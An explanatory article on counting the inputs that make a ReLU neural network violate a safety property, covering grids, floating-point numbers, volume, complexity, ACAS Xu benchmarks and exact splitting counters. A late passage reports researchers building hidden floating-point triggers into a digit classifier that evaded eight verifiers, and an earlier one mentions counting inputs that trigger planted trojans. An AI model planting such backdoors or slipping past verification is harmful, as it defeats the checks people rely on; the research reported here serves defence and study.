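# Counting the inputs on which a neural network breaks a property

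## Networks, properties and the limits of a yes-or-no verdict

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that tries to prove statements about how a trained network behaves on every input in some region. Most tools give a yes-or-no verdict on whether any input in the region leads to an output that the designers have ruled out. The counting version of the problem is to find how many inputs lead to such an output, or what share of the region they fill. It is called #DNN-Verification, where DNN stands for deep neural network and the number sign is a complexity theory convention for problems of counting solutions.

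The demand for proofs comes mainly from safety-critical uses, where testing leaves gaps. For example, engineers had tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues pointed out in *Reluplex* (2017) that even this many tests cannot show that a network behaves correctly on untested inputs.

### ReLU networks and properties

A neural network of the kind treated here is a function that takes a list of real numbers and returns another. It works in layers. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged (the unit is "on") and turns a negative sum into zero (the unit is "off"). The output layer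 often skips the activation function and returns the plain sum. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it is linear on all inputs that share the same on and off units. The whole function therefore consists of flat pieces that meet along creases.

A property consists of a region of inputs and a set of outputs forbidden for inputs in that region. A violating input is one in the region that produces a forbidden output. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the region might contain every image within a small distance of a particular picture of a 7, and the forbidden outputs would be those in which another digit scores highest. Many papers specify the wanted outputs instead. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), for example, defines a property as an implication: if the input lies in one set, the output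 must lie in another. The two forms are equivalent, but a paper's "output condition" may describe either the wanted outputs or the unwanted ones, so it helps to check which form the paper uses before reading its results.

A very small network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, one hidden layer of two ReLU units, and a single output that adds the two units together:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

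The region is the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. An output y is forbidden when it exceeds 1/2. The input (0.9, 0.5) gives y = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which violates the property, while (0.6, 0.5) gives y = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is safe.

It is possible to draw the whole violating set by hand. The first unit switches on below the diagonal x2 = x1, and the second switches on above the other diagonal, x2 = 1 − x1. The two diagonals cut the square into four triangles:

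- In the left triangle both units are off, so y = 0 and every input is safe.
- In the right triangle both units are on, so y = 2·x1 − 1, which exceeds 1/2 exactly when x1 is greater than 3/4.
- In the bottom triangle only the first unit is on, so y = x1 − x2, and an input violates when x2 is less than x1 − 1/2.
- In the top triangle only the second unit is on, so y = x1 + x2 − 1, and an input violates when x2 is greater than 3/2 − x1.

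Together, these conditions mean that every input to the right of the line x1 = 3/4 violates the property. So do the inputs in two triangles to the left of that line. The lower triangle has corners at (1/2, 0), (3/4, 0) and (3/4, 1/4). The upper one is its mirror image, with corners at (1/2, 1), (3/4, 1) and (3/4, 3/4). On the slanted sides of these triangles, y equals exactly 1/2, which is still allowed.

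### What a decision verifier returns

A decision verifier takes a network and a property and looks for an input that violates the property. If one exists, the verifier answers SAT, short for "satisfiable", and normally returns the input it found as a counterexample. If none exists, it answers UNSAT, and the property holds on the entire region. The labels can confuse newcomers because the formula being checked describes a violation, so SAT means that the property fails. For the running example, the answer is SAT, and one counterexample is (1, 0), where y = 1.

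In practice, a tool may also run out of time or give up without reaching a verdict. At the field's annual competition, a tool earns 10 points for a correct yes or no, scores zero for a timeout, an error or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

A method is sound if the results it states are always true, and complete if it settles every instance in finite time. A tool that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Completeness is possible for ReLU networks because there are only finitely many ways to set the units on or off, and each setting leaves a linear problem that standard algorithms can solve. However, n units allow up to 2^n settings. Katz and colleagues proved that the decision problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm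 avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Their own algorithm, Reluplex, delays fixing a unit as on or off until necessary, and they found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

Today's leading tools mostly rely on branch and bound. The tool first computes lower and upper bounds on the network's output over the whole region, usually with a linear relaxation, a pair of linear functions that provably lie below and above the true output. If the bounds rule out every forbidden output, the region is safe. If a trial input violates the property, the answer is SAT. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem in two, either by cutting the region into smaller cells or by treating "unit on" and "unit off" as separate cases, and repeats the process on each part, where the bounds are tighter. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, computes the bounds on graphics processors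 and includes the conditions from earlier splits when computing later bounds. According to *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026), the competing tools NeuralSAT, Marabou and PyRAT also use forms of branch and bound.

The left half of the running example, where x1 is at most 1/2, shows how the method works with crude bounds. On this half, neither x1 − x2 nor x1 + x2 − 1 can exceed 1/2, so y is at most 1, which is too loose a bound to decide anything. Cutting the half at x2 = 1/2 gives two cells with tighter bounds. In the lower cell, x1 + x2 − 1 is never positive, so the second unit contributes nothing and y is at most 1/2. In the upper cell, x1 − x2 is never positive, so the first unit contributes nothing and y is again at most 1/2. Both cells are therefore safe, and the answer for the left half is UNSAT.

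Soundness in this sense is a property of algorithms that compute with exact real numbers, but most tools use floating-point arithmetic and make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error in their implementation and repaired it when it passed 10^-6, but they said that this does not guarantee soundness. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and the rules could in principle count both as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran every submitted input through one fixed reference program and allowed no tolerance on the input region. A counterexample whose output missed the forbidden set by no more than 10^-4 still earned its points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise a tool that had answered UNSAT. Ladner and colleagues call the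 new rule a compromise because the reference program also makes rounding errors.

### What a SAT answer leaves open

If a verifier returns UNSAT, there are no violating inputs to count. A SAT answer establishes only that there is at least one. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, the paper that named the counting problem, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) checked two networks against the same property, with every input between 0 and 1. Both networks had five inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. A decision verifier would return SAT for both, but the estimated violation rate, meaning the share of the input region that violates the property, was between 8.42% and 13.2% for one network and between 91.73% and 96.23% for the other. These intervals come from a randomised method with a stated confidence of at least 99%, used because an exact count had not finished in 24 hours. They are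 so far apart that the uncertainty hardly affects the comparison.

Marzari and colleagues claim several uses for a count of violating inputs. A developer could use it to rank models that all fail the same property and pick the one that fails on the fewest inputs. The developer could also guide training by trying to reduce the count. Finally, the count gives an estimate of the probability of error, although the violation rate equals that probability only if inputs are spread evenly over the region, which real inputs seldom are.

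The paper's other two proposals are shielding, in which a separate mechanism blocks the network's action whenever the current input is in the violating set, and adding violating inputs to the training data. Both require a list or map of the violating inputs, which a method that only estimates their share of the region does not supply. Some algorithms for this problem produce a map as a by-product and others do not, so the intended use affects the choice of method.

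### ACAS Xu and the property φ2

Much of the research on verification and counting uses the same set of networks, which came from an experiment with ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu tells an aircraft whether to hold its course or turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table that together take up less than 3 megabytes. The networks are an early prototype, and results about them do not carry over to any system in service.

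Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units each. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

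Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and the networks and properties became a standard benchmark. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) turned them into 186 instances and gave each tool about two minutes per instance. The original runs had taken from seconds to days.

The property that matters most for counting is φ2. It covers encounters in which the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres) and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster. In these encounters, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest of the five scores, which would mark it as the worst option. This is a mild demand, because the network may still advise a turn.

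Katz and colleagues tested φ2 on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than "clear of conflict". They found violating inputs for 35 of them and proved the property for the remaining one. Marzari and colleagues later reported 34 failing networks, as did *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023). By either figure, more than 30 networks receive the same SAT verdict on φ2, and researchers can tell them apart by counting the violating inputs.

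According to Katz and colleagues, however, the violations of φ2 later turned out to be acceptable behaviour. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that has just been told to turn may keep receiving turn instructions even when the intruder is distant. Whether an input that violates a property is dangerous depends on how well the property captures danger.

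### Where the counting problem came from

Researchers first counted violations with formal guarantees for a simpler kind of network. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) noted that training is a statistical process, so a trained network can be expected to have some bad inputs. Designers usually claim that a network behaves well with high probability, and a single counterexample does not refute that claim. The researchers used counting to answer three questions: how many slightly altered inputs a network misclassifies, how many inputs trigger a hidden "trojan" behaviour planted by an attacker, and how often changing a sensitive attribute such as gender changes the prediction.

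Their tool, NPAQ, handles binarised networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1 and every unit outputs one of two values. NPAQ translates such a network into a Boolean formula, and the number of ways to make the formula true equals the number of violating inputs. Existing software can approximate that number to within a chosen factor and with a chosen confidence. NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 test formulas within 24 hours each, on networks with up to 51,410 parameters. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) produced approximate counts with independently checkable certificates for 86% of the queries in a robustness benchmark for binarised networks, compared with 4% for the earlier approach.

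None of this transfers directly to networks with real-valued weights and inputs. A developer could binarise such a network and then count violations, but binarising can change which inputs violate the property, so the count would describe a different network. Marzari and colleagues therefore posed the problem in 2023 for general networks, without translating them into Boolean logic.

Other researchers had meanwhile reached much the same problem by trying to compute a network's preimage, the set of inputs that the network sends into a given set of outputs. If those outputs are the forbidden ones, the part of the preimage inside the region is the violating set, and its size is the count. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) trace this work back to Dathathri, Gao and Murray in 2019 and Matoba and Fleuret in 2020.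 They add that Kotha and colleagues addressed the same problem in 2023, independently of the #DNN-Verification paper and under a different name.

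## What is being counted: grid points, machine numbers or volume

A count of violating inputs depends on what qualifies as one input. The network in the running example accepts any pair of real numbers, and the unit square contains infinitely many pairs. Three methods give a finite answer: counting the points of an evenly spaced grid over the region, counting the numbers that a computer can store, and measuring volume. The results can differ by a factor of 40 for the same network and property.

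### The violating set, the count and the two rates

Marzari and colleagues describe an instance of the problem by a network N, a precondition P that picks out the input region, and a postcondition Q that picks out the forbidden outputs. The violating set, written Γ, contains every input that meets both conditions:

Γ = { x : P(x) and Q(N(x)) }

The #DNN-Verification problem asks for |Γ|, the number of elements in this set. The violation rate divides that number by the number of inputs in the region:

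violation rate = |Γ| / |{ x : P(x) }|

The safe rate is the share of the region outside Γ, so it equals one minus the violation rate. It is also the violation rate of the property with its allowed and forbidden outputs swapped. A method that computes only lower bounds can therefore give an upper bound on the original violation rate if it is run on the swapped property and the result is subtracted from one.

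The notation varies between papers. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines Γ in the same way but also uses it for the set of safe inputs, so a reader has to check which set each formula measures.

These definitions work for finite sets but not for a continuous region. A ReLU network is a continuous function, so if y exceeds 1/2 at one input, it also exceeds 1/2 at every input close enough to that one. Therefore |Γ| is either zero or infinite, unless the forbidden outputs include the threshold itself, in which case Γ can also be a finite set of isolated points. When |Γ| is infinite, the violation rate is infinity divided by infinity. The paper on safe regions responds by treating the number of points as a proxy for volume, while the original counting paper assumes that the inputs are discrete.

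### Counting on a grid

Suppose each input of the running example can take only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The square then contains 11 × 11 = 121 points. All 33 points with x1 equal to 0.8, 0.9 or 1 violate the property. At x1 = 0.7, only the four points with x2 equal to 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1 violate it, and at x1 = 0.6, only the two with x2 equal to 0 or 1 do. In total, 39 points violate the property, or 32.2% of the grid.

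The count changes with a finer grid or a small change to the property. The running example forbids outputs above 1/2, but a designer could just as well have forbidden outputs of at least 1/2.

| Grid step | Points in the square | Violating if y > 1/2 | Violating if y ≥ 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 39 (32.2%) | 45 (37.2%) |
| 0.01 | 10,201 | 3,175 (31.1%) | 3,276 (32.1%) |
| 0.001 | 1,002,001 | 313,000 (31.24%) | 314,001 (31.34%) |

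The count grows about a hundredfold with each extra decimal digit, so it means little unless the grid is known. The rate, however, approaches 5/16, or 31.25%, as the grid becomes finer. If each side of the square has n steps and n is a multiple of 4, then 5n²/16 + n/2 of the (n + 1)² points violate the strict version of the property. The "at least" version adds the n + 1 points where y is exactly 1/2, which raises the rate by 1/(n + 1) but doesn't change the limit.

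Marzari and colleagues use the same kind of grid in their two-input example. At two decimal digits, they count 8,951 violating points out of 10,201 and report a violation rate of 87.7%.

A coarse grid can also miss every violation. Suppose the running example forbade outputs strictly between 0.41 and 0.49. At every point of the 0.1 grid, y is a multiple of 0.1, so none of the 121 points violates this property. The violating inputs still fill 6.2% of the square, in a narrow band between the grid points. A count of zero on a grid is therefore much weaker than an UNSAT answer for the continuous region. Katz and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 against an earlier verification method that replaced a neighbourhood of inputs with a finite set of points. Its UNSAT results relied on the assumption that those points correctly represented the whole neighbourhood.

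### Measuring volume

As the step size shrinks, the grid rates approach the volume of the violating set divided by the volume of the region. This ratio does not depend on the step size or on where the grid starts. In two dimensions "volume" means area, and for the running example the ratio is exactly 5/16, which a later section derives piece by piece.

The volume rate is also the probability that an input drawn uniformly from the region violates the property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) seeks lower and upper bounds on this probability for φ2 on the ACAS Xu networks, using a uniform distribution over the φ2 region. The paper describes this as "quantifying the number of violations", so papers that appear to report counts may be reporting volumes.

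In the running example, the violating volume is the same whether the property forbids y > 1/2 or y ≥ 1/2, because the inputs where y is exactly 1/2 form line segments, which have no area. The choice usually doesn't affect the volume, but it can when a ReLU network is constant over a whole piece of its input region. In the left triangle of the running example, y is 0 everywhere, so the violation rate would be 75% if the property forbade y > 0 and 100% if it forbade y ≥ 0. Thresholds of zero are common in practice, and a ReLU unit outputs exactly zero whenever it is off, so the choice between > and ≥ needs some care.

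Measuring volume can also miss violations. If the property forbade y ≥ 1, every input on the right-hand edge of the square would violate it. A decision verifier would correctly return SAT, but the volume rate would be 0% because the edge has zero area. This cannot happen if the forbidden inequality is strict, because any violating input then comes with a small neighbourhood of others with positive volume.

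### Counting machine numbers

Marzari and colleagues assume a discrete input space and argue that "for all practical purposes, this is not a limitation", because the grid can be as fine as a machine's decimal precision allows. Whether the argument works depends on how the representable values are spaced.

The argument is sound for the violation rate if the grid is evenly spaced, as it is for a fixed number of decimal digits. The table above shows how quickly the rate approaches the volume ratio in two dimensions, and on a grid with many digits it would be closer still. But computers normally store network inputs as floating-point numbers, which are not evenly spaced.

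Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, write a floating-point number as

±(1 + k/2^p) · 2^E

where k is a whole number from 0 to 2^p − 1 and E is the exponent. In the common 32-bit format, p is 23. For each exponent there are 2^23 numbers, about 8.4 million, spread evenly between 2^E and 2^(E+1). The interval from 1/2 to 1 contains 2^23 numbers, and so does the interval from 1/4 to 1/2, which is half as long. The density keeps doubling towards zero.

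There are 126 such blocks between 0 and 1, and the actual format adds one more block of the same size for zero and the smallest numbers. Of these 127 blocks, 107 lie below 2^−20, which is about one millionth, so 84% of the non-negative 32-bit numbers below 1 are smaller than that.

This strongly affects the running example. No input violates the property unless x1 is greater than 1/2, and only one of the 127 blocks lies there. The violation rate over all pairs of 32-bit numbers in the square is therefore below 0.8%, compared with 31.25% by volume. Suppose a developer stores the first input as 1 − x1 instead and adjusts the network to match. The new violating set is a mirror image of the old one and has the same area. But it includes every input whose first coordinate is below 1/4, and 125 of the 127 blocks lie there, so the rate over machine numbers rises above 98%. Both rates depend mainly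 on how close the violating set is to zero, so neither is very informative about the network.

The claim that discretising at machine resolution is harmless holds for evenly spaced values, but not for floating-point numbers if each one counts equally. Random sampling avoids the problem as long as the generator samples uniformly over the interval rather than over bit patterns.

For some networks, a count is the natural measure. Each pixel of an 8-bit greyscale image takes one of 256 evenly spaced values, with nothing in between. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image may move up or down by at most one level, there are up to 3^784 possible images, a number with 375 digits. This count is finite and has a clear meaning without any choice of grid. A verifier that treats pixels as real numbers could return a counterexample that matches no 8-bit image. A count is also the natural measure for the binarised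 networks on which researchers first counted inputs, as long as those inputs are also binary.

### Checking a published count for ACAS Xu

The difference between a count and a rate affects one of the best-known results in this field. For network 2.7 of ACAS Xu, Marzari and colleagues report with at least 99% confidence that at least 2.35% of the φ2 region violates the property. They say this means at least 23,547 violating points at three decimal digits.

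A grid over the unit square with three decimal places per input has 1001², or 1,002,001, points, and 23,547 is 2.35% of that. The calculation therefore fits a network with two inputs that both run from 0 to 1, but the ACAS Xu networks have five inputs.

The size of the correct grid follows from the bounds of φ2. The ACAS Xu networks take normalised inputs, and according to the documentation of DNNV, a verification framework, this means subtracting a mean from each value and dividing by a range. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a verification platform, lists the normalised bounds for a related property, φ1. *SpecRepair* (2021) gives φ1 and φ2 the same input region, so the bounds apply to both:

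| Input | Normalised range | Values at three decimals |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0.6 to about 0.67986 | 80 |
| Direction to the intruder | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1,001 |
| Heading of the intruder | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1,001 |
| Speed of the network's own aircraft | 0.45 to 0.5 | 51 |
| Speed of the intruder | −0.5 to −0.45 | 51 |

Multiplying the entries in the last column gives about 2.08 × 10^11 grid points. At a violation rate of 2.35%, roughly 4.9 billion of these points are violations, about 208,000 times the published number. "At least 23,547" is true as a lower bound but greatly understates the result. The error does not affect the rate, which is what the paper's tables report.

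Even the corrected count depends on the units. The intruder's speed runs from 0 to 60 feet per second in this region. At three decimal digits, that range contains 60,001 values in feet per second but only 51 after normalisation. Counts from two papers are comparable only if both used the same grid, whereas rates are comparable as long as the grids are fine and the regions match.

### How much the number of digits matters

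The same paper includes a test of the effect of rounding on φ2. The researchers ran CountingProVe, the randomised method behind the intervals quoted earlier, with inputs rounded to one, three or five decimal digits. They recorded the width of the resulting interval for the violation rate and the running time:

| Decimal digits | Width of the interval (percentage points) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8 ± 2.2 | about 213 minutes |
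| 3 | 2.83 ± 0.19 | about 242 minutes |
| 5 | 2.2 ± 0.38 | about 315 minutes |

Marzari and colleagues chose three digits for their main experiments as a compromise between time and accuracy. Using five digits takes about 30% longer and narrows the interval by only 0.6 percentage points.

The bounds of φ2 suggest why rounding to one digit works badly. If the rounding applies to the normalised inputs, the region contains only one value for the distance (0.6) and one for each of the speeds (0.5 and −0.5). The two angles have 11 values each, so the five-dimensional region contains only 121 points. At five digits it contains about 2 × 10^21.

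However, the test measures only the width of the interval. The researchers could not check how close the interval lies to the true rate for the continuous region, because the exact count timed out on these networks too. A narrow interval on a grid could still be slightly off from the volume, as the 0.01 grid is in the running example.

### Why exact counting is hard

Marzari and colleagues prove that #DNN-Verification is #P-complete. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, where the task is to find how many solutions exist rather than whether one exists. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all. It would also give fast algorithms for every NP problem, because a solution exists whenever the count is above zero.

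The proof reuses a construction by Katz and colleagues that turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and each variable becomes an input equal to 0 or 1. The network computes "not c" as 1 − c. For a clause with terms q1, q2 and q3, it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which equals 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of these clause values, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them are true. If the property forbids that output, each solution of the formula matches exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the solutions, which is a standard #P-complete problem.

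This construction relies on inputs that are either 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues also described a version for real inputs between 0 and 1, with an additional part meant to keep every input within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. As printed, that part computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. This condition excludes nothing. Even an input of 1/2 passes, because it gives 0. Alsmann and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues only with claiming that the decision problem is NP-complete, and credit Sälzer and Lange with showing it in 2021. Sälzer and Lange's proof forces each input to be exactly 0 or 1. The violating inputs are then isolated points with no volume, so the volume rate is zero whether the formula has no solutions or many.

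The published reduction therefore leaves open how hard it is to compute the volume, but a different construction shows that this is hard too. Each of the m inputs ranges over [0, 1], and a variable is true when its input x is above 1/2. The network computes x − 1/2 for each variable in the formula and 1/2 − x for each negated variable, takes the largest of the three values in each clause, and outputs the smallest of these over all clauses. ReLU units can do this because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), and a minimum works similarly. If positive outputs are forbidden, each solution of the formula contributes a box with sides of length 1/2. The volume rate is then the number of solutions divided by 2^m, so computing the volume exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions.

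Marzari and colleagues point out in their paper on safe regions that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a count within a constant factor of the true one. Such an algorithm would have to distinguish a count of zero from a count of one, which would settle the decision problem. This does not rule out estimates with a fixed additive error, such as one percentage point, or randomised methods that allow a small chance of failure.

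### From real numbers to deployed arithmetic

So far, the arithmetic inside the network has been exact. A deployed network rounds after each operation, which can change whether an input violates the property. In the running example, the exact output at the grid point (0.7, 0.2) is 1/2, but in standard 64-bit arithmetic 0.7 − 0.2 comes out about 5.6 × 10^−17 below 1/2. If the property forbade y ≥ 1/2, the point would violate it in exact arithmetic but not in 64-bit arithmetic.

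For most networks, this kind of rounding should affect only inputs very close to the boundary of the violating set, so it should have little effect on the rate. It can matter much more if somebody designs the network to exploit it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, where a verifier correctly bounds the exact real-valued output, from practical soundness, where it correctly bounds the output of the program that actually runs. The main difficulty is that the result of a floating-point sum depends on precision and on the order of the terms. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the 1 is lost to rounding.

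The researchers built such sums into a classifier of handwritten digits as hidden triggers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Other versions responded to the order of addition, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once. On a graphics processor, one of these classified 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

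They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. None reliably detected the trigger based on precision or the hardest trigger based on order. A violation rate computed from the real-valued model could be just as misleading for these networks, since almost the entire region could change from safe to violating when the network is run on another machine. These networks were deliberately built as attacks, though, so the results do not show that ordinary networks behave this way.

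In some environments, the order of operations varies from run to run, so the same input can produce different outputs. Szász and colleagues treat the output as a set of possible values and require all of them to be safe. A count on this basis would include every input that can produce a forbidden output, even if it rarely does. They do not offer a practically sound verifier, but they expect one would need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed and known order of operations.

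Verifying a network in its deployed arithmetic need not be harder in principle. Alsmann and colleagues prove that the decision problem remains NP-complete for networks with fixed-point or floating-point numbers when the property consists of linear conditions. A violating input is a short string of bits that can be checked by running the network on it. For the same reason, counting the violating machine numbers is in #P. But that count would still give most of its weight to inputs near zero, so estimating how much of the region is unsafe would require weighting each machine number by the width of the interval that rounds to it.

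## Exact counting with a yes-or-no verifier

A decision verifier returns yes or no for one query about one region, but a developer can call it repeatedly and combine the results into an exact count. The amount of computation this takes depends on how the developer chooses the queries.

### Blocking one input at a time

The simplest exact counter works on a grid. It runs the verifier to find a violating input, adds a condition that excludes that input, and repeats until the verifier returns UNSAT. The count is the number of SAT results. Without the added condition, the verifier may return the same counterexample again. Marzari and colleagues similarly note that running a decision verifier several times gives no information about the number of violations.

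This method needs one verifier call for each violating input, plus a final call that returns UNSAT. The running example has 3,175 violating points at step 0.01, so it takes 3,176 calls. At step 0.001, it takes 313,001. The method is impractical for ACAS Xu. Network 2.7 has roughly 4.9 billion or more points that violate φ2 at three decimal digits, and α,β-CROWN took about 8 seconds to find one. At that speed, listing them all would take over 1,200 years. On a continuous region, the process would never end, because removing single points leaves the violating volume unchanged.

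### Splitting cells with two questions

The exact algorithm that Marzari and colleagues proposed in 2023 settles whole cells at once. It starts with the entire input region as one cell and proceeds as follows:

1. Ask whether the cell contains a violating input. If the answer is UNSAT, the whole cell is safe and adds nothing to the count.
2. Otherwise, ask whether the cell contains a safe input. This is the same kind of query with the allowed and forbidden outputs swapped. If the answer is UNSAT, every input in the cell violates the property, so the algorithm adds the cell's full size.
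3. If both answers are SAT, the cell is mixed. Cut it into two equal halves and repeat the procedure on each.

Dividing the final count by the size of the region gives the violation rate. The counter can use any sound and complete decision verifier, so it benefits from improvements in those tools.

The table shows the first steps on the running example, with cuts that alternate between x1 and x2. Inputs on a cut belong to the left or lower cell.

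| Cell | Violating input? | Safe input? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | SAT | SAT | Cut at x1 = 1/2 |
| x1 ≤ 1/2 | UNSAT | not asked | Safe |
| x1 > 1/2 | SAT | SAT | Cut at x2 = 1/2 |
| x1 > 1/2, x2 ≤ 1/2 | SAT | SAT | Cut at x1 = 3/4 |
| x1 > 3/4, x2 ≤ 1/2 | SAT | UNSAT | Violating, area 1/8 |
| 1/2 < x1 ≤ 3/4, x2 ≤ 1/2 | SAT | SAT | Cut at x2 = 1/4 |
| 1/2 < x1 ≤ 3/4, 1/4 < x2 ≤ 1/2 | UNSAT | not asked | Safe |
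| 1/2 < x1 ≤ 3/4, x2 ≤ 1/4 | SAT | SAT | Still mixed, area 1/16 |

The results for the upper right quarter of the square mirror these. After 23 calls, the algorithm has proved 5/8 of the square safe and 1/4 of it violating. Two mixed squares with sides of 1/4 remain.

The rule about inputs on a cut affects the outcome. On part of the line x1 = 3/4, y is exactly 1/2, which is allowed. If the cell to the right of that line included its left edge, the verifier would return SAT for the second question, and the algorithm would have to keep splitting a cell in which all the other inputs violate the property.

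On the 0.01 grid, the algorithm needs 510 calls with this order of cuts to make every cell uniform, less than a sixth of the number blocking needs. With a step of 0.001, blocking takes about a hundred times as many calls, while splitting takes only about ten times as many, or around 5,000. Splitting makes most of its calls along the boundary between safe and violating inputs, and a line crosses about ten times as many points when the grid is ten times finer.

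### Why the splitting does not end on its own

In each of the two remaining squares, the boundary runs diagonally from corner to corner. Cutting such a square into four equal squares gives one safe square, one violating square and two mixed squares, each with the same diagonal boundary at half the scale. After k rounds there are 2^(k+1) mixed squares with a total area of 1/2^(k+3). After ten rounds, 2,048 mixed squares cover 0.012% of the region. The mixed area never reaches zero, because no finite collection of axis-aligned boxes can fill a triangle exactly.

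The same is true of any ReLU network whose violating set has a slanted boundary, and training does not favour boundaries parallel to the axes. Marzari and colleagues say that their methods do not require discretisation if the verifier can handle continuous inputs. This is true of each step, since both questions make sense for a continuous cell and the cell's volume can replace its number of points. But the full algorithm stops only if there is a limit on how small the cells can become.

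A grid provides such a limit. Once a cell contains a single grid point, the counter can run the network on that point and finish. This also works with a verifier that treats inputs as real numbers, because a box with no violations among its real-valued points has none among its grid points. The result is exact for the grid. Alternatively, the counter can stop at a minimum cell size, which leaves some volume undecided and gives only lower and upper bounds on the rate.

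### What an incomplete verifier does to the count

An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown" when the correct answer is UNSAT. Marzari and colleagues warn in a footnote that this can make the final count too high. Whether that happens depends on how the counter treats "unknown" answers.

The safest choice is to treat "unknown" like SAT and split the cell. This wastes time on cells that a complete verifier would settle at once, but the smaller cells usually have tighter bounds. On a grid, the final count is still correct if the counter evaluates each remaining single point directly. If the counter stops at a minimum cell size, some cells remain undecided. Counting them as violating makes the total too high, as in the footnote, while leaving them out makes it too low.

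A wrong UNSAT is much worse than an "unknown". A wrong UNSAT to the first question makes the counter discard a cell that contains violations, and a wrong UNSAT to the second makes it count safe inputs as violating. No later step in the algorithm would detect either mistake.

### Running times and the effect of dimension

Marzari and colleagues tested the algorithm with BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, on a desktop computer. For three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, it found violation rates of 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05%, in 234, 196 and 210 minutes respectively. The time did not increase with the rate, which is consistent with running time depending on the boundary of the violating area rather than its size. On a network with ten inputs and hidden layers of the same size, the algorithm timed out after 24 hours, as it did on the five-input and ACAS Xu networks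 discussed earlier.

Dimension has such a large effect because the boundary has only one dimension fewer than the region. If the cells have width h, a boundary that crosses a d-dimensional region passes through roughly 1/h^(d−1) of them. Halving the width therefore multiplies the number of mixed cells by 2 with two inputs, by 16 with five and by 512 with ten, while the undecided volume only halves in each case. More units can increase the number of mixed cells further, since a network with more creases can have a longer and more complicated boundary.

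Suppose that, for φ2 on the three-digit grid, a slanted boundary crosses the region once along the input for the direction to the intruder, for every combination of the other four inputs. There are 80 × 1,001 × 51 × 51 combinations, about 208 million. If each needed its own small final cell, and each cell took one second, the count would take more than six years. A boundary nearly parallel to some of the axes would need fewer cells, so the real number could be much lower.

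### ProVe: many cheap questions at once

ProVe reduces the time by using a test that needs much less computation and running it on many cells in parallel on a graphics processor. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli introduced it in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* in 2021, two years before the #DNN-Verification paper. They also introduced the term "violation rate".

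ProVe replaces both queries with interval arithmetic. It takes the lowest and highest value of each input in a cell and carries these limits through the network, one layer at a time, to get a range that must contain the output. The cell is violating if the range contains only forbidden values, safe if it contains none, and undecided otherwise. ProVe stores all undecided cells as rows of one matrix and halves them with a single matrix multiplication. The paper uses SAT to mean that the property holds, the reverse of the convention in later work.

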